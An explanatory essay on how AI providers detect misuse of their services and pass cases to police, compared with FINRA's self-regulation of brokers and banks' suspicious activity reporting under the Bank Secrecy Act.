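# How AI providers and government enforcers divide the investigation of misuse

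## Who does what when an AI service is misused

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI service and can see how people use it. OpenAI, for example, runs the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic runs Claude. Misuse happens when someone uses such a service to cause harm or commit a crime, such as planning an attack, defrauding people, breaking into computers or abusing children. The provider often holds the first evidence, but it cannot search a home, arrest anyone or bring a charge. Those powers belong to enforcers, which are public bodies such as police forces, prosecutors and regulators. The investigation therefore has to pass from the provider to enforcers at some point. The rules on when that happens and who decides vary with the kind of crime, and many are still unsettled for AI services.

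### The stages of a case

A case usually starts with a flag, an automated signal that a conversation or account may break the provider's rules. At this point, no person has reviewed it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools the company uses to raise flags, including classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

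Next, the provider's misuse team, the staff who handle flagged accounts, reviews the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. At OpenAI, a reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case up for closer study.

The provider then warns the user, suspends the account or closes it. OpenAI also tries to find and ban the same person's other accounts. Most cases end here, with only the company and the user involved. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Anthropic bans accounts for breaches of its terms of service and for use from unsupported regions as well as for dangerous conduct, so the figure is a poor measure of how many users meant harm. It seems unlikely that a person reviewed each account before it was banned. Users appealed 398,000 times,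 and Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals.

A small share of cases lead to a referral, which is a report about a user that the provider sends to the authorities, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. OpenAI investigates potentially serious cases more deeply and notifies police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026, but gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country or outcome.

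For some crimes, companies send reports to a clearinghouse, which sorts them and passes them on to the police. The main American example is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which takes reports of child sexual abuse material through its CyberTipline. According to OpenAI, a report may contain details of the user and the victim and the illegal content itself, and NCMEC staff review it before sending it to police. The process for reporting threats of violence is less settled. In one case, OpenAI sent a referral about a farmer in Brazil to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry.

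The state then investigates and prosecutes. Police establish who the user is and whether the danger is real. Prosecutors decide whether to bring a charge, and a court decides whether it is proven.

*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida case from September 2026 in which Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the chats of a woman who had allegedly told Claude of a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. An employee read the chats, and the company judged the threat credible and told local police. The woman now faces a felony charge of making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary.

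*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) treats a referral as a series of separate information flows, each with its own purpose. The user writes to get a reply, software scans the text for risk, an employee reads it to decide on a referral, and the police receive it to prevent harm. A prosecutor then wants it as grounds for punishment. Cheon and colleagues argue that each step needs its own justification, so a good reason to warn the police does not automatically justify using the conversation to convict someone.

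### What the provider knows and what the police can do

The provider's great advantage is its access to the conversation. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that a search for "how to bomb" is very hard to interpret on its own, whereas a chat contains far more information (reprinted in The Star as *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, 2026). The provider can also cut off an account within moments of deciding to, without involving a judge.

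An AI company lacks information about most of the user's life outside the chat. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, said in the same article that judging a threat means finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to carry it out. A company can find some of this in public sources. Police can also check criminal and firearms records, knock on the door, question relatives and, with a warrant, search the house. OpenAI concedes, in a passage Rijo quotes, that police and others bring "critical authority, context and real-world reach".

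Enforcers must also follow fair procedures that do not bind providers. A suspect can have a lawyer, see the evidence and argue before a judge, whereas a provider's misuse team decides in private under rules its employer wrote. In the Brazilian case, authorities held the farmer for 54 days on an accusation that he had discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A company may have no reason to include the replies in an urgent warning, but a defence lawyer needs them.

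Marple thinks the police, not the company's employees, should judge whether a threat is credible. Zadig's team at Yahoo does at least a first assessment itself, and has staff with police backgrounds to do it. Marple's view is attractive for the last step, deciding whether to treat someone as a suspect. It cannot cover the whole process, because someone has to choose which conversations the police see, and only the provider can do that.

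### Two errors and who pays for them

A misuse team will either miss some dangerous users or refer some harmless ones to the police, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a service has 800 million weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT has, according to The Star, and one in a million of them, or 800 people, is planning an attack. If the software flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000, it will catch 720 planners and about 80,000 harmless users, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. Human reviewers are there to filter out the wrong flags, but if they clear doubtful cases they will miss some of the 720 planners, and if they refer those cases they will send police to some of the 80,000 harmless users.

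When a provider fails to report a dangerous user to the police, people can be killed or injured. In February 2026, a user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the user's account eight months earlier but had not told the police. Such a failure becomes public, and the provider then faces questions from governments and the press.

When an AI provider reports a harmless user to the police, that user suffers most of the harm. People can produce alarming text when they write fiction, vent or joke, and so can researchers who invent threats to test a chatbot. OpenAI has said it worries about sending police after people over nothing, because an interrogation can be so distressing. Monitoring in schools gives some idea of how often this could happen. Fortune (2025) reported that Gaggle, a program that watches students' accounts, sent more than 1,200 alerts to a school district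 in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. District officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. The comparison is loose, since the alerts covered more than violence and went to school staff rather than police, but school staff also have power over students.

Referrals can harm other people too. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that more reports might swamp the police, who can do little with tips that are not timely and specific. Users who fear a referral, including those who most need to be steered towards help, may also stop confiding in a chatbot. Cheon and colleagues cite only indirect evidence for this, a study that found fewer visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance.

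Referrals of users who turn out to be harmless are much harder to count than missed attacks. None of the six American companies whose policies Cheon and colleagues read (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI) said that it tells users after referring them, so a person whom the police looked into and then dropped may never find out. This would presumably push companies to refer too many users, but Marple describes an opposing pressure, since a company that hands over a chat about a shooting may also be handing over proof that its product helped.

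### Four legal routes from provider to enforcer

A conversation with an AI service can reach the police in four ways, which differ in who takes the first step and whether the provider has a choice. The details below apply to the United States because the largest providers are based there.

A provider decides for itself whether to make a voluntary referral. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law written with email in mind, generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of private communications. The important exception for threats allows, but does not require, a provider to tell the authorities when it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious physical injury. Police can also request an emergency disclosure, but the provider may refuse. OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

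Providers have no such choice when the law requires them to report what they find. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a federal statute requires a provider that gains actual knowledge of child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC as soon as "reasonably possible". The duty applies even when no one is in immediate danger, and it accounts for nearly all the reports providers make. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026, compared with the 200-odd police referrals of the following quarter.

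A duty to search would go further than a duty to report, because it would require providers to look for misuse. The child-protection statute expressly disclaims any duty to search, which has helped it survive in court. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies, but a company that searches because the state requires it may count as a government agent. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, quotes a federal appeals court: "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Zadig raised the concern about companies becoming government agents in response to a proposal that chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do. On the court's reasoning, his objection is much stronger against a duty to search than against a duty to report. De Mello Barreto also points out that a duty to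 report may discourage companies from looking for misuse, since they must report whatever they find.

The fourth route starts when an enforcer serves the provider with a warrant or subpoena, which the provider must answer. A judge issues a warrant on evidence of a crime. A subpoena is easier to get and normally yields only account details, such as a name or email address. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that both a user's prompts and a model's replies are "contents" under the Stored Communications Act, so police need a warrant for either. The argument rests mainly on two decades of rulings that treat exchanges between a person and a website as communications. Pfefferkorn also cites an affidavit in which a federal agent relied on the Act to get a warrant for ChatGPT data, but acknowledges that the agent may have copied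 a template. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act covers chatbots directly. OpenAI acts as though it does and requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 requests for content and 620 for other data.

One case can involve more than one route. A provider might voluntarily give the police a few alarming messages and leave them to get a warrant for the rest, which is roughly what Cheon and colleagues recommend.

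### Three invented cases

In the school case, a user tells a chatbot over several evenings about attacking a school. The user names the building and describes a weapon, but gives no date and does not say whether the weapon is real. No federal duty to report applies. The provider may refer the user if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency, but the missing date makes that hard to judge. Cheon and colleagues would normally require imminent harm, with a narrow exception for conversations that show concrete preparation, such as getting a gun.

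In the extortion case, someone uses a coding model to build programs that break into company networks, lock the files and demand payment. Nobody's life is obviously at risk, so the emergency exception is hard to apply. The provider can ban the account immediately, but the user can open another with a competitor the same day. Other companies could use what the provider knows about the programs, but the provider may not know who the victims are.

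When a user uploads a picture that matches the fingerprint (hash) of a known image of child abuse, the provider must report it once it knows what the picture is. Hash matching led to 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued, whose results are more open to doubt than a hash match.

### Three design questions

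Whether the provider refers the school case depends on the referral threshold, the test a case must meet before the provider passes it on. A threshold has to specify how serious the harm, how strong the evidence and how near the danger must be. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, *Between 988 and 911* proposes human-reviewed referrals for threats that are credible, specific and imminent. It leaves less clear cases to the provider's discretion, with the American crisis line 988 as a possible source of help. The school case might well fail that test because it lacks a date.

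Information sharing is the harder problem in the extortion case. The law has to specify what a provider may share, and whether it may share it with other providers as well as the police. It also has to specify whether the provider gets information in return, since a misuse team that never learns how its referrals turned out cannot easily improve them.

The last element is the liability shield, a rule that protects a provider from lawsuits or penalties. Depending on its design, it can cover a mistaken report, the sharing of data, or a decision not to report. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks American states for this kind of safe harbour for good-faith work against child abuse material. If the law punishes providers only for missing cases, cautious ones will report weak cases to protect themselves, which is known as defensive reporting. A shield that covered every report, however weak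 the evidence, would give them little reason to stop.

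## From 1938: securities firms police themselves under a public regulator

American stockbrokers have worked for almost ninety years under a tiered model, in which private firms handle most cases and pass the serious ones to public authorities. The brokers' version has a middle tier, a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. Some people want a similar body for AI, and the brokers' record gives a fair idea of what it could and could not do about misuse.

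### How the three tiers came about

In 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and put it in charge of the stock exchanges, private clubs that already disciplined their own members. But much trading took place off the exchanges, among thousands of dealers the SEC could not realistically watch. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations that would make rules and punish members under SEC supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door. The dealers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers in 1939, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

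Joining was voluntary at first. Members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which was a strong reason to join. Some firms still stayed out, and the SEC eventually had to supervise them itself. In 1983 Congress ended that arrangement and required nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join.

Each firm now supervises its own brokers. FINRA examines the firms and disciplines both firms and brokers. The SEC oversees FINRA and brings its own civil cases, while the Department of Justice prosecutes crimes. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), a staff of roughly 3,700 oversees about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered people.

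### One case, from the firm to the prosecutor

Suppose a customer writes to her brokerage that her broker took $60,000 from her account and sent it to a friend's company. Under FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements*, the firm must report any written complaint that alleges theft, regardless of the amount or whether the firm believes it. The firm has 30 calendar days from when it knew or should have known of the complaint, so it can't avoid the duty by leaving the letter unopened. This standard is stricter than the actual-knowledge test for reporting child sexual abuse material.

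The firm investigates and fires the broker, and it must also report the dismissal to FINRA under Rule 4530, which covers suspensions and fines above $2,500 as well. The firm must also report when it concludes that it or one of its brokers has broken a securities law, but only in larger cases. A broker's violation must be reported if it has widespread impact, has a significant monetary result or is repeated. The firm's own violation must be reported if it has widespread impact or results from a serious failure of the firm's systems that involves many customers, many errors or large sums.

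The rule therefore sets a low reporting threshold for events that anyone can verify, such as a complaint or an indictment, and a higher one for matters of judgement. This seems a sensible way to limit defensive reporting, because a firm need not report every small breach to protect itself.

FINRA's investigators then demand records and testimony. If the evidence supports a charge, the broker can settle by signing a letter that accepts the penalty, or contest the charge before a hearing panel, which may include people from other firms. A broker who loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. FINRA can order the money repaid, impose a fine, and suspend the broker or bar him from the industry for life.

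FINRA cannot send him to prison, and it can do nothing to the friend, who does not work for a member firm. It must refer both matters to the police, prosecutors or another regulator. Bryan Smith, FINRA's head of complex investigations, told Congress that its authority is "generally limited to member firms and their associated persons".

*Statement of Bryan Smith* (Smith, 2026) describes a real case that is closer to the misuse of an AI service, because the suspects were outsiders. People in China posed on social media as American investment advisers, talked victims into buying a stock, and sold their own shares once the price had risen. A brokerage noticed unusual and possibly illicit proceeds and told FINRA, which passed the information to the FBI and the Department of Justice. Investigators seized more than $200 million, and prosecutors indicted seven people. FINRA also searched its complaint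 files, found over 200 victims, and told each how they might recover their money.

### How many cases go up the ladder

FINRA referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement in 2025. That year it also barred 187 people and suspended 235, and it expelled one firm and suspended four. It ordered $17.1 million in restitution and collected $77.6 million in fines.

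Disciplinary actions are harder to count. FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 730 new ones for 2024, including minor violations and cases that FINRA resolved on behalf of stock exchanges. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 in 2025, down from 552 in 2024. The firm used FINRA's monthly reports, news releases and databases, and its 2024 total is well below FINRA's own, so comparing its 431 with FINRA's 730 would exaggerate the decline.

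In 2024 FINRA made 1,369 referrals, nearly twice its number of disciplinary actions, although its main job is to discipline its members. One reason is that FINRA resolves many investigations informally or without action, and these do not appear in the count of disciplinary actions. It also monitors trading across the markets, an average of 716 billion events a day in 2024. Much of the suspicious trading it finds is presumably by people who are not brokers, and FINRA can only refer them.

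FINRA's yearly figures do not include how many referrals led to charges. Smith told Congress that it is "not unusual" for referrals to end in prosecutions and penalties, and gave several examples, but an official defending the system would choose its successes. Without an outcome for each referral, the rise from 1,369 to 1,729 referrals could reflect better detection, more crime or a lower threshold for making a referral.

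### Why firms and brokers cooperate

FINRA has more power over people's livelihoods than private bodies have in most industries, mainly because membership is compulsory. A brokerage that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot leave and keep trading with the public, and a broker whom FINRA has barred cannot move to another member firm.

FINRA cannot issue a subpoena, but its Rule 8210 requires members and their staff to hand over records and testify, and it can bar anyone who refuses. In *D.L. Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation* (2002), brokers under criminal investigation tried to stop such interviews by FINRA's predecessor, NASD, by invoking their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. A federal appeals court ruled against them because that right applies against the government and NASD was acting as a private body. FINRA would have less freedom if courts decided that it was working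 for the state, as would an AI provider that scans its users' chats.

Member firms pay for most of this through fees based on their trading, income and staff numbers. FINRA had operating revenues of about $1.7 billion in 2025, far more than a small public agency could expect, and it needs no taxpayer money. It leaves fines out of its operating budget and does not consider them when it sets employees' pay, which reduces the incentive to fine firms to raise money.

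Public agencies are supposed to hold the private regulator accountable. FINRA must file new fees and rules with the SEC, which can also examine FINRA's budget, governance and enforcement. The Government Accountability Office audits the SEC's supervision.

Courts also give SROs such as FINRA absolute immunity from damages for their regulatory acts, even when a plaintiff alleges bad faith. In *Sparta Surgical v. NASD* (1998), a company whose share offering collapsed after NASD suspended trading could not recover its losses. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), however, another appeals court held that this immunity did not cover advertisements that allegedly promoted a company's stock, because promotion is ordinary business.

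A court may dismiss a suit without ruling on immunity. In *McBride v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2026), a broker sued to have five customer complaints removed from FINRA's public database. The federal district court in Washington dismissed the suit because no federal law authorized it.

The regulator's immunity does not extend to a firm that sends it a report. A broker may sue an employer for defamation over what it told FINRA about the broker's dismissal, and the employer's protection depends on the state. New York's highest court gave employers an absolute privilege in *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), but other states protect only statements made in good faith. An AI provider that refers a user is in the employer's position, so the FINRA precedent is of limited help to it.

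### Conflicts of interest and the Madoff fraud

A regulator may be lenient when the industry it oversees funds it and has seats on its board. In 2025 FINRA approved $150 million in rebates to member firms, almost twice what it took in fines, and reduced its staff by about 500. Both are what one would expect from a regulator that wants to please its members, but they might also be sound management, since FINRA is a non-profit with large reserves and had an excellent year on its investments.

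The largest firms may have more influence than the rest. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* quotes lawyers who found that formal actions against small firms had risen by more than 90% since 2020, while those against large firms had fallen by about 32%. The lawyers say it is debatable whether FINRA is targeting small firms. The counts alone cannot show whether favouritism is the cause, because small firms may also break more rules or lack the compliance staff to catch problems early. An outside review of FINRA's enforcement programme recommended changes to its governance, transparency and consistency in June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026).

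Bernard Madoff is the most embarrassing case. His brokerage was a member of the association for decades, and he had been a senior figure there and chairman of its Nasdaq stock market. He also ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history, paying old investors with new investors' money, until it collapsed in December 2008. FINRA argued that it had no authority over his investment advisory business, where the fraud took place. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 accepted much of this argument but found that FINRA's examiners had come across facts worth investigating further.

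The SEC did no better, though it had authority over advisers. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and never investigated competently. Self-regulation does not deserve all the blame, but dividing the work helped the fraud stay hidden, because the body that regularly visited the firm could treat half of the firm's business as someone else's responsibility. Smith still lists investment advisers among those FINRA does not regulate.

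### Alpine and the limits of private power

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has spent years arguing that FINRA's powers are unconstitutional. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* gives the history. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that the firm had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices, and ordered it to stop and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. A year later, FINRA accused Alpine of breaking that order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it.

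Alpine asked the courts to halt the proceeding, relying partly on the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional limit on giving government power to private bodies that no agency controls. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, barred FINRA from enforcing an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. Expulsion shuts a firm out of the industry at once, and a later victory at the SEC might come too late to save the business. The majority declined to stop the rest of the proceeding, and because it was ruling only on a preliminary injunction, it left the larger constitutional questions open.

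FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC must review a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and the case went back to Judge Beryl Howell, who dismissed it in April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims. The eighth, over the right to a jury trial, would have to go straight to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

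Howell's reasoning rests on the SEC's power to overrule FINRA. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her finding that FINRA may take "the first step" in disciplining a firm but that the SEC can change both FINRA's rules and its decisions. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in similar cases, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record that FINRA compiled under procedures more restrictive than a court's.

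Kennedy has a point about how review works in practice. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* describes a broker, Frank Black, who waited 11 years for the SEC to reduce his penalty and lift a lifetime ban. The Foundation represents Black and is not neutral, but an appeal that took that long would be nearly worthless to most people. The judge in Black's case wrote that FINRA "subverts the constitutional design", but dismissed the suit because the SEC had already finished with the case. Black is taking the case to another appeals court, and Alpine's lawyers have said they will appeal too.

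FINRA has therefore kept almost all of its powers so far, though other challenges are pending. Anyone designing a similar body for AI would be wise to assume that it needs a public agency above it that can reverse its decisions, and that its harshest penalties can't take effect until that agency has reviewed them.

### Proposals for AI

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorize and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

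California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar system. An early version would have had the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to set safety standards and certify AI systems against them. Certification would have been voluntary and given a company a defence in lawsuits over injuries to people or property. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year.

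Both proposals copy the private rule-maker with a public supervisor but leave out compulsory membership, the feature FINRA depends on most. Instead, they try to attract companies by offering members a liability shield. FINRA itself is immune when it regulates, but membership gives firms no such protection against claims by their customers.

In a voluntary scheme with several certifiers, companies could shop for the easiest one. The government could withdraw a lax certifier's licence, but it would have to notice the problem first, and the Madoff case suggests it might not. A provider could also neglect to staff a misuse team or refer dangerous users and still keep its protection if the certification standards didn't require either.

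### Members and their customers

FINRA disciplines people who work in the securities industry, but it has never had the power to punish investors, who are the industry's customers. Most people who misuse AI services are customers of the AI industry, and no self-regulatory organization has authority over them.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone banned about 18 times as many accounts as there are people registered with FINRA. Brokers have passed an exam, registered under their real names and agreed to FINRA's rules as a condition of the job, while a chatbot user may have supplied only an email address. FINRA could never give each banned user a hearing and three levels of appeal. Without a similar process, a shared list that shut people out of every AI service would be open to Alpine's objection, and the people on it would have far less money for lawyers than Alpine did.

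An AI SRO could still discipline providers for how they deal with misuse. Brokerages face penalties for failing to supervise their staff, and providers could face them for ignoring flags, leaving urgent cases unread overnight or failing to act on a credible threat. Rule 4530 would be a decent template for reports about a provider's own failures, with firm deadlines for specific events and a higher threshold for matters of judgement. Someone outside the company could then check how it decides which users to refer, though these rules would not make that decision for it.

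The body could also act as a clearinghouse for tips, as FINRA did when a brokerage alerted it to the Chinese stock scheme. FINRA could recognise the pattern, knew whom to call at the FBI, and had complaint files the brokerage could not see. For AI misuse, this referral work looks more useful than the disciplinary work FINRA is better known for. But even in finance, FINRA handles only some of the reports, because a separate law requires brokerages, like banks, to report suspicious customers directly to the US Treasury.

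## From 1970: banks report suspicious transactions

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which limits banks' secrecy despite its name, banks now send the Treasury suspicious activity reports (SARs), confidential reports of transactions that they suspect involve crime. The system covers the ordinary customers of a whole industry, as a reporting duty for AI services would. It has also run long enough to show what can happen when the state punishes private firms for failing to report.

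### Records, cash reports and the Constitution

In 1970, Congress was worried that some large banks had stopped photocopying cheques, so investigators could no longer trace payments, and that Americans were using banks in secretive countries to evade tax and other laws. The Bank Secrecy Act let the Treasury make banks keep records of their customers' identities and payments. It also let the Treasury demand reports, and the early rules required one for each cash transaction above $10,000. Banks sent the cash reports to the government automatically, but released the other records only in response to legal process, such as a subpoena.

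In June 1972 bank customers, a bank, the California Bankers Association, the American Civil Liberties Union and others sued. They argued that a bank that copies its customers' records on government orders acts as a government agent, and so seizes those records without a warrant. A lower court upheld the record-keeping requirements but struck down the domestic reporting requirements, because the Treasury could in theory have used the Act to demand every detail of a person's finances.

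The Supreme Court upheld both in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), judging only the rules the Treasury had written, not the harshest ones it might write. According to de Mello Barreto's summary, the rules survived partly because investigators needed legal process to see the records, and because the rules covered specific kinds of transaction and had a clear link to law enforcement. The Court did not decide what rights depositors have when a bank reports their cash transactions, because none of the customers had shown that they made transactions large enough to be reported. Justice Powell joined the majority but warned that much wider reporting could reach "intimate areas of an individual's personal affairs".

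Mitch Miller of Georgia lost on broader grounds two years later. After firefighters found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey in a warehouse he rented, Treasury agents subpoenaed his two banks, which handed over copies of his cheques and deposit slips without telling him. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in these papers because they were the banks' business records, and a customer who reveals his affairs to a bank "takes the risk" that it will pass them to the government. The Court called the banks' failure to notify him legally irrelevant, "however unattractive it may be". It also stressed that cheques are not confidential communications, which is harder to say of a conversation with a chatbot.

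Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which lets customers sue over improper disclosures. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida* (1997), the Act let a bank volunteer a tip containing only the account holder's name and the nature of the suspected crime. Investigators then needed legal process to get the records themselves. Cheon and colleagues recommend much the same sequence for chats.

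### From fixed amounts to suspicion

A $10,000 threshold is easy to apply, but launderers evade it by splitting large sums into deposits just below it, a practice known as structuring or "smurfing". Congress therefore authorised the Treasury in 1992 to require reports of suspicious transactions of any kind. At that time banks sent criminal referral forms to the FBI and other agencies. A rule that took effect in 1996 replaced these with a single form, sent to one place and stored in one database, which belongs to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

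The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, describes the vagueness of "suspicious" as intentional. It prevents launderers from learning what amount is safe and makes banks keep working out how laundering is done. But it also means a bank can rarely be sure it has complied, whereas anyone can check whether it reported a $12,000 cash deposit.

The current rule is in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the government's online text as of August 2026. A bank must report a transaction, or a set of transactions, of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

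- the money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to disguise such money;
- someone designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

Under the words "has reason to suspect", a bank can break the rule without suspecting anything if the facts it had should have made it suspicious. The last item does not require the bank to name a crime. For money services businesses, such as firms that wire cash abroad, the eCFR lists a lower threshold of $2,000.

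Suppose a florist who usually deposits $1,000 a week brings in $9,500 in cash on three successive days. None of the deposits triggers a cash report, but together they exceed $5,000 and look like structuring. If she can show that she has just sold her delivery vans, the bank may have a reasonable explanation. Otherwise it must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If the matter needs immediate attention, as an ongoing laundering scheme does, the bank must also telephone the police at once.

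The report is short, but the bank must keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to FinCEN or the police on request. Under the old arrangement in the Right to Financial Privacy Act, a tip only gave investigators a reason to seek the records, whereas with a SAR they can also get the supporting records from the bank.

Nobody at the bank may tell the florist about the report, and officials who know of it are under a similar ban. If her lawyer demands a copy in a lawsuit, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. Secrecy stops a launderer from moving the money before the police arrive, but it also stops an innocent customer from correcting a mistake. AI users are in the same position when providers choose not to tell them about a referral.

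### The safe harbour and the dispute over good faith

Subsection (g)(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance § 5318* protects a bank that reports a possible violation to a government agency. The bank is not liable "to any person" for the report, or for not telling the customer about it. The protection also covers the bank's directors and employees, and it applies to claims under federal law, state law and contracts. It does not apply against the government, which can still prosecute a bank for a false report or fine it for failing to file one.

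Courts disagree about whether a bank must have acted in good faith to be shielded from lawsuits. Patricia Lopez sued First Union, alleging that it had given federal agents access to her wire transfers based only on their "verbal instructions". The government later seized about $271,000 from her account and, after a settlement, kept $108,359. The Eleventh Circuit let her suit over the transfers proceed, holding that the shield covers a report of possible crime only when the bank has a "good faith suspicion". Two years later the Second Circuit read the same provision as "an unqualified privilege", a phrase that appears in vLex's *Whitney Nat. Bank*.

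The fullest discussion is in the First Circuit's *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (2003). Palmer Stoutt, a businessman, had fallen for a scam that involved leasing $10 million of Treasury bills. To pay the $300,000 deposit, he drew against a cheque from an account he knew did not hold the money. His bank reported him to the FBI for suspected cheque fraud. Agents arrested him and a grand jury indicted him, but prosecutors dropped the charges within months. He sued the bank for defamation and malicious prosecution.

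The court ruled for the bank. The statute does not make a bank's protection conditional on good faith, and Congress had removed such a condition from an earlier draft. The bill's author had wanted "the broadest possible exemption from civil liability". The judges found the policy arguments more evenly balanced. A good-faith test depends on what bank employees believed, which is hard to settle without a trial, so even honest banks would face expensive lawsuits. People who lie in a report can still lose their jobs or go to prison. The judges also thought that the authorities would filter out bad reports, though the authorities had charged Stoutt before they changed their minds. The report about him was at least reasonable, since he admitted that he knew the money was not there.

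The First Circuit reaffirmed this view in a later suit against Fidelity, according to Money Laundering News' *First Circuit Confirms Broad Civil Immunity for Filing a SAR* (2019). SIFMA's *AER Advisors v. Fidelity Brokerage Services* (2018), a brief in that case from the securities industry's trade association, had argued that with narrower immunity, firms would risk penalties from regulators if they failed to report and lawsuits from customers if they did report. According to Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018), banks in most of the country are immune from civil suits over a SAR even if they maliciously file a false one.

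*Lopez* and *Stoutt* may conflict less than they appear to. According to Lopez, her bank opened her records because agents asked, without having reported any suspicion of its own. A court could protect reports that a bank initiates, but not informal favours to the police, and still decide each case as its judges did.

### Questions from the police and between banks

SARs carry information from banks to the government. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act added a channel from the government to banks and another between banks.

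Under section 314(a), an investigator with credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering can ask FinCEN to send a suspect's name to financial institutions across the country. The institutions search their recent accounts and transactions and tell FinCEN whether they have a match. The investigator then needs a subpoena or similar process to get the details. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects, which went to 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 matches. A match shows that the person was a customer and does not establish guilt, but it saves the investigator from sending thousands of subpoenas to find the right bank.

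Section 314(b) lets institutions that register with FinCEN exchange information about suspected laundering or terrorism, and shields them from liability if they follow the rules. If the florist's money moves to a second bank the same afternoon, the first bank sees only cash coming in and the second sees only a transfer. Together they can recognise the pattern and file a joint report. When a user banned by one AI provider opens an account with a competitor, each company likewise sees only part of the activity.

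The scheme is voluntary, and banks use it fairly rarely. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) reports just over 6,100 registered institutions, and more than 7,200 had registered by fiscal 2025. About 65,500 SARs, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such an exchange. The count excludes exchanges that cleared a customer, which may be as valuable as those that led to a report.

### What the reports are worth

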